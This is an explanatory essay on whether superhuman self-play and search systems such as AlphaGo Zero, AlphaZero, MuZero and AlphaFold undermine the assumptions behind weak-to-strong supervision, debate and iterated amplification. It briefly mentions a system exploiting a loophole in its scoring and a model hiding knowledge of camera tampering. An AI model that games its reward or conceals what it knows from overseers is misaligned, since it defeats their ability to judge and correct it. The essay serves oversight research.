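# Superhuman self-play and search systems as a challenge to two assumptions of AI oversight

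## What do the two oversight methods assume, and what is the challenge to them?

Oversight of an AI system means judging its outputs well enough to train it or to decide whether to rely on it. This is easy for simple tasks. A person can tell whether a photograph shows a cat, and a short program can determine who won a game of chess. Oversight becomes difficult when the system does a task better than its overseer. Researchers call the search for methods that still work in such cases *scalable oversight*. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), such a method must stay reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning being judged.

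Developers of language models have long relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This works only as well as the ratings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the code would do what the user asked or be safe to run. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a developer wants a model to work out which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records, and somebody has to know which answers are right.

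*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can compute the signal for winning at Go, and a person can provide one for driving well by demonstrating or judging. Other tasks, such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, are "beyond human scale", meaning one person can't do the job or take in enough of it to grade an attempt. Someone could judge an economic policy by growth figures several years later, but a system learns very slowly from such a delayed signal.

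Two families of methods are designed for these tasks. The first is meant to get good behaviour from the strong model while its supervisor remains weak, and the second is meant to make the supervisor stronger.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

In weak-to-strong supervision, a developer takes a strong model that has already gone through pretraining (the long first phase, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text) and trains it further on labels from a weaker supervisor, some of which are wrong. The supervisor would eventually be a person, but Burns and colleagues used a small model instead. They found that the strong model usually performed better than its supervisor, but worse than it would have if trained on correct labels.

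A strong model that learns perfectly from a weak supervisor will also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expected better because a model that can write complicated code, for example, should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The *elicitation assumption* is that the strong model already represents what the supervisor wants, so a weak supervisor need not teach it a new ability, only "elicit what the strong model already knows". The post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* gives truth as an example. Developers would train a model on questions that people can answer, hoping that it will apply the concept of truth to questions that people cannot answer.

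*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) examines how much the strong model must know beforehand, in a simplified case with small two-layer networks. Each input is described by $d$ numbers, and each task depends on one hidden direction in that $d$-dimensional space. From pretraining, the strong model has a smaller subspace of $s$ dimensions that contains the direction, but it does not have the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that a weak teacher's labels then lead the strong model close to the right direction in about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, a number that does not depend on $d$ apart from logarithmic factors. So "already knows" can mean having only a good idea of where to look. However, the proof assumes that the weak teacher has itself learned the direction almost exactly, an advantage that a person supervising a skill no person has would lack.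 The guarantee also leaves some error, which depends partly on the teacher's own errors.

### Decomposed oversight

Methods that strengthen the supervisor assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption explicitly. Reviewing a research paper, for example, generally takes less effort than writing one. A clearer example from computer science is the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed one is quick because the trip is its own *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a result without repeating the search. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that there are exceptions, such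 as a bare yes or no, which may be as hard to check as to produce, though they expect evaluation to be easier again when the user also asks for an explanation.

When a person can grade outcomes unaided, a *reward model* learns to predict the person's grades, and another system trains against those predictions. But Leike and colleagues list things that people cannot grade unaided, including machine code, a folded protein and the delayed effects of a new gene in an ecosystem. For these they propose recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems that have learned simpler tasks help the person evaluate the next, more capable system. For example, someone judging a novel written by an AI could have AI assistants summarise the plot and trace how the characters develop.

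In iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, a person answers a hard question by putting subquestions to copies of the current model. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue before a human judge, each trying to expose the other's errors, until the dispute narrows to a point the judge can settle. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

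These proposals assume that work is easier to evaluate than to produce, but they also need the *decomposition assumption*, which is that a task too hard to judge whole can be split into steps that a person, perhaps with AI help, can judge. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) states a version of it for amplification, which should keep up with other ways of building AI as long as people can always break tasks that are too hard for them into easier subtasks. Hubinger adds that this condition could fail if some hard problems need flashes of insight that a tree of people consulting one another can't reproduce.

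There was little evidence for the assumption when its proponents first made it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei argue that the assumption is modest, since a team of copies need only do slightly better than one copy for training to make progress, and they point to human organisations that outperform their members. But their experiments used five small algorithmic tasks with hand-written splitting rules, and they acknowledge that such tests cannot show whether people can decompose real problems. Leike and colleagues add that the split must cover every aspect of the outcome, because a system may optimise any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether each assistant's errors grow as the chain of assistants lengthens.

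Later theory has mostly built on the assumption. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that work on scalable oversight generally places the hard problem somewhere in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly broad problem classes in complexity theory, which ensures that some way of certifying the answer exists. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the checker has a description of the whole computation and lacks only the power to carry it out. The paper leaves for future work the case where the checker has no such description because people do not know how to do the task. Playing Go better than anyone alive seems to be such a task.

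### Competence without human examples

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, became superhuman without learning from any human games. A related program, AlphaZero, did the same in chess and shogi.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by reward. The system acts, receives a score for the outcome, and shifts towards actions that lead to higher scores. In Go the score comes only at the end of the game, so the training algorithm has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. A *policy* assigns probabilities to actions, such as the moves a Go program might play in a given position. A *value* is an estimate of how well things will turn out from a given state, such as the chance of winning from the current board. *Search* is computation that examines many candidate moves, programs or proofs before choosing one. In *self-play*, a system generates its own experience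 by playing against copies of itself.

One source of the score is *ground-truth feedback*, a training signal fixed by rules, measurement or a mechanical checker rather than a person's opinion. The rules of Go determine who has won. Laboratory measurements of protein shapes supplied the training signal for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting those shapes. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) traces a line from AlphaGo Zero to AlphaProof, another DeepMind system. AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after training on millions of problems, with a program called Lean checking whether each proof was valid.

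People often cannot follow what such systems do. A famous example is Move 37, from a 2016 match played by AlphaGo, an earlier program that did learn from human games. Leike and colleagues describe it as a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in the program's favour. It interests them because a brilliant move and a cheat can look alike to an overseer, who has to tell them apart. A system that has found a loophole in its scoring also does something no one expected and gets a high score.

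### The argument against both methods

The challenge to oversight can now take the form of an argument.

1. Some superhuman competence is not *latent in human data*: it is not implicit in what people have written or recorded, so no model could acquire it by imitating or predicting that record. AlphaGo Zero's play beyond human level is the standard example.
2. People cannot check the steps by which such a system reaches its results. Irving and colleagues themselves grant that nobody can judge a move of AlphaZero's without being roughly as strong as AlphaZero.
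3. Weak-to-strong supervision needs a strong model that already represents what the supervisor wants. Decomposed oversight needs steps that a person can judge.
4. Future general systems may gain their competence in the way these programs did.
5. Both methods may therefore fail on future general systems, for which people would need them most.

Several inferences in this argument need testing, above all the step from "not latent in human data" to "not latent in the model". Knowledge is *latent in the model* if the trained network represents it internally, whatever its source and even if the outputs do not express it. The elicitation assumption is about the model, so the argument needs a further premise to connect AlphaGo Zero's training data, which included no human games, to what the network represents.

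Burns and colleagues already draw the distinction as a caveat to their own results. Many of their test tasks had probably appeared in their language models' pretraining data, at least indirectly. A superhuman model might instead acquire its most important abilities without any demonstrations of them, through reinforcement learning or self-supervised learning (predicting parts of raw data from other parts). Burns and colleagues call such abilities latent, and their intuition is that these would be harder to elicit. The strongest form of the argument requires that eliciting them be impossible, which is a much stronger claim.

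If a program chooses a move only after searching thousands of continuations, the network by itself may not represent that the move is good. Part of the program's competence would then lie in the search, and a supervisor who trained only the network might find no knowledge of the move's quality to elicit.

A supervisor may want to elicit either a model's skill or an honest report, in human terms, of what the skill is doing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and "knows" that someone has tampered with a camera, though nothing on the screen reveals it. According to ARC, the research organisation that published the report, the core difficulty is learning a mapping between the AI's model of the world and a human's. A network trained only by self-play, unlike one trained on human text, has had no exposure to human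 concepts, so the lack of human data could obstruct an honest report even if the network contains the whole skill.

The claim that people cannot check the steps is also ambiguous. "Steps" could mean the system's moves or the parts into which an overseer splits the job of judging them, and these need not match. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei say that a model trained by amplification may solve a task quite differently from the way the person broke it down. A *step check* tests whether each move or inference is sound, while an *outcome check* tests whether the final result meets the goal. A novice who cannot judge AlphaZero's move can still check the outcome by counting the score at the end. Irving and colleagues treat AlphaZero as an instance of debate in which the rules of Go replace the judge.

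Ground-truth feedback let these Go programs pass human level, but where such feedback covers everything that matters, training needs no human judge. The argument therefore applies to future general systems only if they can gain their skill from such feedback while people must still judge something it leaves out. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* names science, strategy, law and medicine as fields where people can no longer reliably grade superhuman work. It also holds that a shortage of trustworthy reward is what keeps AI systems from learning without limit from data they generate themselves. If those fields never get a scoring rule as dependable as that of Go, general systems may have to keep learning them largely from human records and human judgement, and AlphaGo Zero would be a poor guide to how they turn out.

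## How did programs become superhuman at Go and chess without human games?

Self-play had produced a strong program a quarter of a century before AlphaGo Zero. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. It began with random weights, so its first games were aimless and could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game between people. After each move, the training rule shifted the network's previous forecast of the result towards its new one. At the end of the game, the rule shifted the last forecast towards the actual result. Over many games, this spread information about who wins backwards from final positions to early ones.

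A network that received only the number of checkers at each location reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was about as good as Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games. Tesauro then gave the network the features he had designed by hand for Neurogammon, which encoded concepts that experts use. He called the resulting performance "truly staggering" in *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*. Later versions also searched a short way ahead, and one of them lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. TD-Gammon came close to the best human players without human games, but it still relied on human ideas about which features of a position matter.

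### AlphaGo began with human games

Go was harder for programs than backgammon or chess. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, against about 35 and 80 in chess, so no program can work through every continuation. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe two ways to cut the work down. A value estimate lets the search stop partway through a line of play instead of following it to the end of the game. A policy lets the search concentrate on a few plausible moves and neglect the rest. AlphaGo learned both, using four separate components:

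- A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the player's move in 57.0% of positions that it had not seen in training.
- A much simpler "rollout" policy also learned from human moves, using small patterns of stones. It was right only 24.2% of the time, but it needed 2 microseconds to choose a move where the policy network needed 3 milliseconds, so AlphaGo could use it to play a position out to the end very quickly.
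- A second policy network started as a copy of the first and then played against earlier versions of itself. After a win, training made the moves it had played more likely, and after a loss less likely. It went on to win more than 80% of its games against the network that only predicted human moves.
- A value network learned to predict the winner from 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the second policy network had played against itself.

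Silver and colleagues first tried to train the value network on human games. The network memorised the results, and its error was 0.37 on new games, about twice the 0.19 on the games it had trained on. When they trained it on self-play positions instead, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.234 on new positions and 0.226 on the training positions. So even in 2016, AlphaGo learned to judge who was winning from self-play games, though the network that played those games had started out copying people.

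Human games most directly influenced which moves AlphaGo examined. In its search, the network that predicted human moves worked better than the self-play network, even though the latter played better on its own. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016, in the match that included Move 37.

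### How AlphaGo Zero chooses a move

For some problems, as DeepMind (2017) put it when announcing AlphaGo Zero, human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, therefore dropped the human games, the hand-made input features and the rollouts. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks. Its input is a stack of 19 × 19 grids showing where each player's stones are now and where they were over the previous seven turns, plus one grid for whose turn it is. It has two outputs:

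- $p$, a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board, and passing);
- $v$, a number between −1 and +1 that estimates whether the player to move will lose or win.

Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, rather than simply playing the move with the highest $p$. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the search stores a prior probability $P(s,a)$, a count $N(s,a)$ of how often it has tried the move, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions it reached by trying the move. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero spent about 0.4 seconds on each move, running 1,600 simulations. Each simulation has four parts.

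1. *Select.* The search starts at the current position and follows one move after another through the tree, each time taking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
2. *Expand.* It adds this position to the tree, with all its legal moves at zero visits.
3. *Evaluate.* The network processes the new position once. Its $p$ becomes the priors of the new moves, and its $v$ becomes the estimate of who is winning.
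4. *Back up.* The search goes back along the path it took. It adds one to the count of every move on the path and updates each average to include the new estimate, seen from the side of the player who made the move.

The score in the selection step is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. The network's priors largely determine which moves the search tries early on, but the averages have more influence than the priors as visits accumulate.

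Here is one selection step with invented numbers. A position has three legal moves, the search has already run 100 simulations from it, and $c$ is 1. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bonus for each move is $10P/(1+N)$.

| Move | Prior $P$ | Visits $N$ | Average $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 24 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

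The search selects C, even though the network gave it a prior of only 5% and A has the better average. Suppose the network evaluates the new position beyond C at +0.60. C's average over three visits rises to 0.30 and its score to about 0.43, so the next simulation tries C again. If the evaluation is −0.60 instead, the average drops to −0.10 and the score to about 0.03, and the search goes back to A. The search can therefore end up favoring a move that the network initially rated low, because such a move still gets a few trials, and it gets more if the positions beyond it look good.

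When the simulations are finished, the program chooses its move by visit count. The search probability of each move is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where the "temperature" $\tau$ controls how much chance enters into the choice. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game $\tau$ is 1, so the program picks each move in proportion to its visits and the games differ from one another. After that $\tau$ is close to zero and the program plays the most visited move.

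### How AlphaGo Zero learns from its own games

Training needs a record of each position $s$ in a self-play game, together with the search probabilities $\pi$ at that position and the eventual result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

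The first term is the squared error in the network's prediction of the winner. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities $p$ equal the search's probabilities $\pi$. The third is regularisation, a small penalty on large weights that makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

In the invented example, suppose C turns out to be strong and the search ends with 300 visits to A, 100 to B and 1,200 to C. At a temperature of 1, $\pi$ is about 0.19, 0.06 and 0.75, while the network's own probabilities were 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The second term of the loss is about 2.40, and it would fall to about 0.70 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. If the network had estimated $v$ at 0.1 and the player went on to win, the first term would be $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Training reduces both errors a little. After many similar positions, the network assigns a high probability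 to moves like C without any search, and the next search starts from better probabilities.

As the loop repeats, a better network makes the search stronger, the stronger search plays better games, and those games give the network better targets. Reinforcement learning researchers call this policy iteration, and AI safety researchers have compared it with iterated amplification.

The rules are the loop's only outside source of information about good play. They determine the final result $z$ and score any simulation that reaches the end of a game. Everything else in the training data comes from the program's own search. The initial weights are random, so the value estimates and priors are meaningless at first, and the earliest useful training signal has to come from the results of nearly random games.

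A program that learns only from its own games could get stuck in one style of play, so Silver and colleagues took two precautions. They added random noise to the network's prior move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the search might try even moves the network had given a low probability. They also tested each new version of the network in 400 games against the best version so far, and used it to generate further training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

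### How strong AlphaGo Zero became, and how much of that came from search

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run lasted about three days and used 4.9 million self-play games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. The second run used a network with twice as many blocks of layers, lasted about 40 days and used 29 million self-play games.

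They then rated the program from the second run on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. They tied the scale to human play by including the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. All the programs had five seconds per move.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
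| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without search | 3,055 |

The bottom row shows a player that simply chose the move with the highest $p$, without search. It was nearly as strong as the program that beat the European champion, so the network had learned a great deal about Go. But it was almost 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol and 2,130 points below the same network with search, against which it would practically never win a game. On these figures, most of what put AlphaGo Zero beyond the best human players came from running the search during play, so an overseer who examined only the network's preferred moves would be examining a much weaker player.

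However, the rating does not show how much the network represents internally. The bare player used only the policy output, not the value output that the search uses at every new position. A network could also contain useful information about a position without expressing it in either output.

To find out what human games would have contributed, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the moves in KGS games. They tested both networks on professional games from another collection.

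| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, three days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves but worse at predicting who would win their games, though one sentence in the paper's main text states the reverse. It also produced a weaker player, which AlphaGo Zero overtook within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues take this as a sign that AlphaGo Zero "may be learning a strategy that is qualitatively different to human play".

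This is fairly good evidence that imitation would not have produced AlphaGo Zero's skill, which is the first premise of the argument against the two oversight methods. It does not prove that the skill was absent from the human record, because the test covered only one way of learning from one collection of amateur KGS games. There was also a large overlap with human play, since the self-play networks' first choice matched the professional's move in about half of the positions.

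AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept the hand-made features and the rollouts. The score was 89 to 11 in a 100-game match with longer thinking times. Human data was therefore unnecessary for reaching this level, but the match does not show that human data did any harm, because the two programs differed in several ways.

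Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was familiar to Go players. During training, its self-play games included several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals use. It later preferred variations that had been unknown. It sometimes learned things in an odd order by human standards. Beginners learn early about "ladders", chases in which one player threatens capture move after move across the board, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training.

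### AlphaZero and MuZero removed more of what was specific to Go

AlphaGo Zero still used a symmetry specific to Go. The rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, so each position yielded eight training examples. Chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack this symmetry because, for example, pawns move only forwards. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), describes AlphaZero, which did not use symmetry. AlphaZero also changed the value to an expected result, to allow for draws, and stopped testing each new network against the previous best. It used the same network architecture, algorithm and nearly all the same settings for the three games, but trained a separate network from scratch for each.

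Their opponents in chess and shogi were Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs that relied on knowledge from human experts.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses and 839 draws | about 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | about 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | won 61% of games | about 13 days |

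The short training times required a lot of hardware, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the self-play games. Chess programs had been superhuman long before AlphaZero, whose advance was to reach and pass that level without expert knowledge. It also searched much less than rival programs. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, and still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network made up for this by directing the search to the most promising lines. So although search accounts for much of the strength, as AlphaGo Zero's ratings showed, it does so only because the network is good at deciding where to search.

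AlphaZero's search still needed the rules to compute the position each imagined move would produce. MuZero, which DeepMind described in a preprint in 2019 and in *Nature* in 2020, learned a model to use in place of the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) divides this model into three functions. The first turns the observed board into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers inside the network. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and produces the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third produces a policy and a value from any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a board. The tree search runs entirely on hidden states.

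Training used sequences of five moves from real games to reduce the errors in the predicted rewards, values and policies at each move. A hidden state only had to lead to accurate predictions. It didn't have to correspond to a legal board position, or even contain enough information to reconstruct one. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. When Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the Go program up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, its search still worked as well as one that used the exact rules.

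MuZero still trained on games played by the real rules, with the result of each game as the reward, but its search no longer needed a simulator supplied by a programmer. This extended the method to 57 Atari video games, where MuZero set a new record for average performance.

Search during play helped MuZero much less in the Atari games than in Go. Its performance rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues infer that by the end of training the policy network already captured the benefits of search, though they also suggest that errors in the learned model may have limited the gains from further search. How much a program's skill depends on search during play therefore varies by task.

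### Superhuman play without any search

A program for Generals.io, an online strategy game, shows that self-play can work without tree search. Each player expands an army across a grid and tries to capture the opponent's base. Players see only their own territory and the cells next to it, and both move at the same time, twice a second. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) started with a randomly initialised network of about 15 million parameters. The network learned by playing against its current self, without any human games. It received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no intermediate rewards for things like capturing territory.

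The training method is a *policy gradient*, as in AlphaGo's second policy network. AlphaGo Zero's network had a search to imitate, which showed it better moves than its own. A policy gradient has only the results of the moves actually played. The algorithm estimates an *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ for each action, meaning how much better or worse things turned out than the value estimate had predicted. It then raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. Straka and colleagues used a common version, Proximal Policy Optimization, which maximises

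$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right].$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the action divided by its old probability. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio more than $\epsilon$ from 1 in a single round, which keeps one lucky game from changing the policy too much.

Straka and colleagues trained the final agent for seven days on four graphics processors, then entered it on the game's public ladder for two months. It finished first in all ten weekly standings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18, counting some games played after that period.

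The first of these records is unlikely to be due to luck, but the second is weaker evidence because it rests on only 50 games. "Superhuman" also means less here than in Go, because Generals.io has only several thousand active players, people haven't studied it for centuries, and two moves a second may suit a program better than a person. Still, the agent is clearly stronger than the game's best human players. Straka and colleagues cite another, related policy-gradient program that reached superhuman play in the board game Stratego.

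Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the Generals.io agent picks its actions directly from its network's output, so whatever makes it superhuman is in the network. This difference matters for the elicitation assumption. Straka and colleagues found most of the network hard to interpret, with the exception of one component. After the two armies had met but before the agent had seen the enemy general, this component's attention was strongest within one patch (3 × 3 cells) of the general's true location 79% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. The network seems to represent where the hidden general might be, although no person gave it labels for this during training. Straka and colleagues caution that they have not shown that the policy uses this representation.

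### What people supplied and what they left out

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but people still designed the system and built some knowledge of Go into it. Silver and colleagues list that knowledge. The program had the complete rules, including which moves are legal, when a game ends and how to score it. They chose a scoring system that still works when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, because the human systems are ambiguous in that case. The network's input had the shape of the board, and the training used the board's symmetries. People also adapted the network's architecture from image recognition, wrote the search algorithm and tuned its settings with an automatic optimiser.

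Straka and colleagues could not start training on full-sized maps, because a player moving at random almost never finds the enemy general there and would have learned almost nothing from the reward for winning. They began with the two generals two to six cells apart and moved them further apart each time the agent beat a randomly moving opponent in at least 60% of test games. They also gave the network a memory of earlier observations, such as the position of the enemy general once the agent had seen it.

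| Program | Human games in training | Human concepts in the input | Lookahead during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, strongest versions | none | hand-made features from expert play | short search using the rules |
| AlphaGo (2016) | 30 million positions | hand-made features | tree search using the rules |
| AlphaGo Zero | none | none beyond the board and its recent history | tree search using the rules |
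| AlphaZero | none | none beyond the board and its recent history | tree search using the rules |
| MuZero | none | none beyond past observations | tree search using a learned model |
| Generals.io agent | none | memory of past observations | none |

All six programs learned from results determined by the game, and people had completely specified what counts as winning. The designers of the last four left out advice on how to win. They supplied no openings, no estimates of what a piece or position is worth, and no list of bad moves. AlphaGo Zero was even allowed to fill in its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive. This is usually a blunder, and every earlier Go program had a rule against it, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn from its results to avoid it.

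## Where did AlphaFold and the algorithm-finding systems get their competence?

Lists of AI systems that surpassed people without imitating them often include DeepMind's AlphaFold alongside AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Rothman (2023) links AlphaFold to Go in his title, *Starting at Go*, but he also credits the decades of laboratory work on protein structures that supplied AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold therefore learned very differently from AlphaZero. DeepMind's later systems for finding algorithms and proofs resemble AlphaZero more closely, but several of them rely on a language model already trained on human text. These differences bear on the first premise of the argument against the two oversight methods, that some superhuman competence is not latent in human data.

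### AlphaFold 2 learned from laboratory measurements

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps to explain what the protein does. Working out one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, put the number of proteins with a measured shape at about 100,000, against billions with a known amino-acid sequence. Their program, AlphaFold 2, predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen from three inputs:

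- the protein's own amino-acid sequence;
- an *alignment*, which lines up the sequences of related proteins position by position;
- *templates*, the measured structures of a few similar proteins, where any exist.

The alignment contains information about shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together. A mutation in one often survives only if a matching mutation occurs in the other, so positions that change together across many related proteins are probably close together in space. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on this information. Its accuracy falls substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, while going beyond about 100 adds little. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the alignment to find roughly the right shape and can then refine the details without it.

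AlphaFold's training labels came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. The labels are human data in the sense that people chose the proteins, ran the experiments and deposited the results, but they are measurements rather than human judgements. Nobody had to judge whether a predicted shape was right, and most likely nobody could have. The measurements contain some errors. The main accuracy figure that Jumper and colleagues report leaves out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, partly because crystal structures contain artefacts.

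### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a shape

The first stage of the network, the *Evoformer*, has 48 blocks of layers and works on two tables. One holds information about the alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other holds information about every pair of amino acids, such as how far apart they are likely to be. Each block uses each table to update the other. Many updates to the pair table work on triangles of amino acids. If A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C, so estimates for two sides limit the third.

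The second stage, the *structure module*, treats each amino acid as a rigid piece floating freely in space. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and rotates them into place over several steps. The network then feeds its output back in as input and runs again. The main training loss compares the predicted atom positions with the measured ones as seen from each rigid piece in turn:

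$$\frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\left(\lVert T_k^{-1}x_i-\hat{T}_k^{-1}\hat{x}_i\rVert,\ d_{\max}\right).$$

$x_i$ is the predicted position of atom $i$, $T_k$ is the predicted position and orientation of piece $k$, and the hats mark the measured values. The cap $d_{\max}$ limits how much any one atom can add to the loss. If a piece faces the wrong way, every other atom appears misplaced relative to it, so the loss penalises orientation errors heavily.

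Jumper and colleagues also trained the network on some of its own predictions, a procedure called *self-distillation*. They used a first version to predict structures for 355,993 sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network from scratch, taking three quarters of its examples from these predictions and one quarter from the Protein Data Bank. The new network received only part of the alignment that the first had used for each protein, so it had to reach the same answer from less information. Self-distillation made the final program considerably more accurate.

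In self-distillation, AlphaFold 2 learned from its own output, as AlphaGo Zero did. The rules of Go provided a new, correct result for every game AlphaGo Zero played, but no new measurements showed whether AlphaFold 2's 355,993 predictions were right. Self-distillation could extend what the network had learned from measured structures to more sequences, but the measurements remained the only outside source of information about shape. Jumper and colleagues note that the network also reaches high accuracy when trained on the Protein Data Bank alone.

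AlphaFold 2 does not search as AlphaZero does, either. For hard proteins, the predicted shape changes several times as it passes through the layers, but each layer revises a single prediction and doesn't compare alternatives. The closest the program comes to search is running five separately trained networks and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence.

In 2020, AlphaFold was the most accurate entrant in CASP14, a blind test of predicting protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4), while the next best entry's was 2.8. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains that were released after its training data ended and had no close match in that data.

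AlphaFold 2 also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. During training, the network learns to predict how well the distances around each amino acid will match the measured structure. Biologists take a score above 70 to mean that the backbone is generally right, and a score above 90 to mean that the prediction is very likely to agree closely with experiment (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025, *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*). Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the score and the true accuracy across 10,795 protein chains. The score is therefore a useful guide, but some confident predictions are wrong.

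### AlphaFold 3 and its known failures

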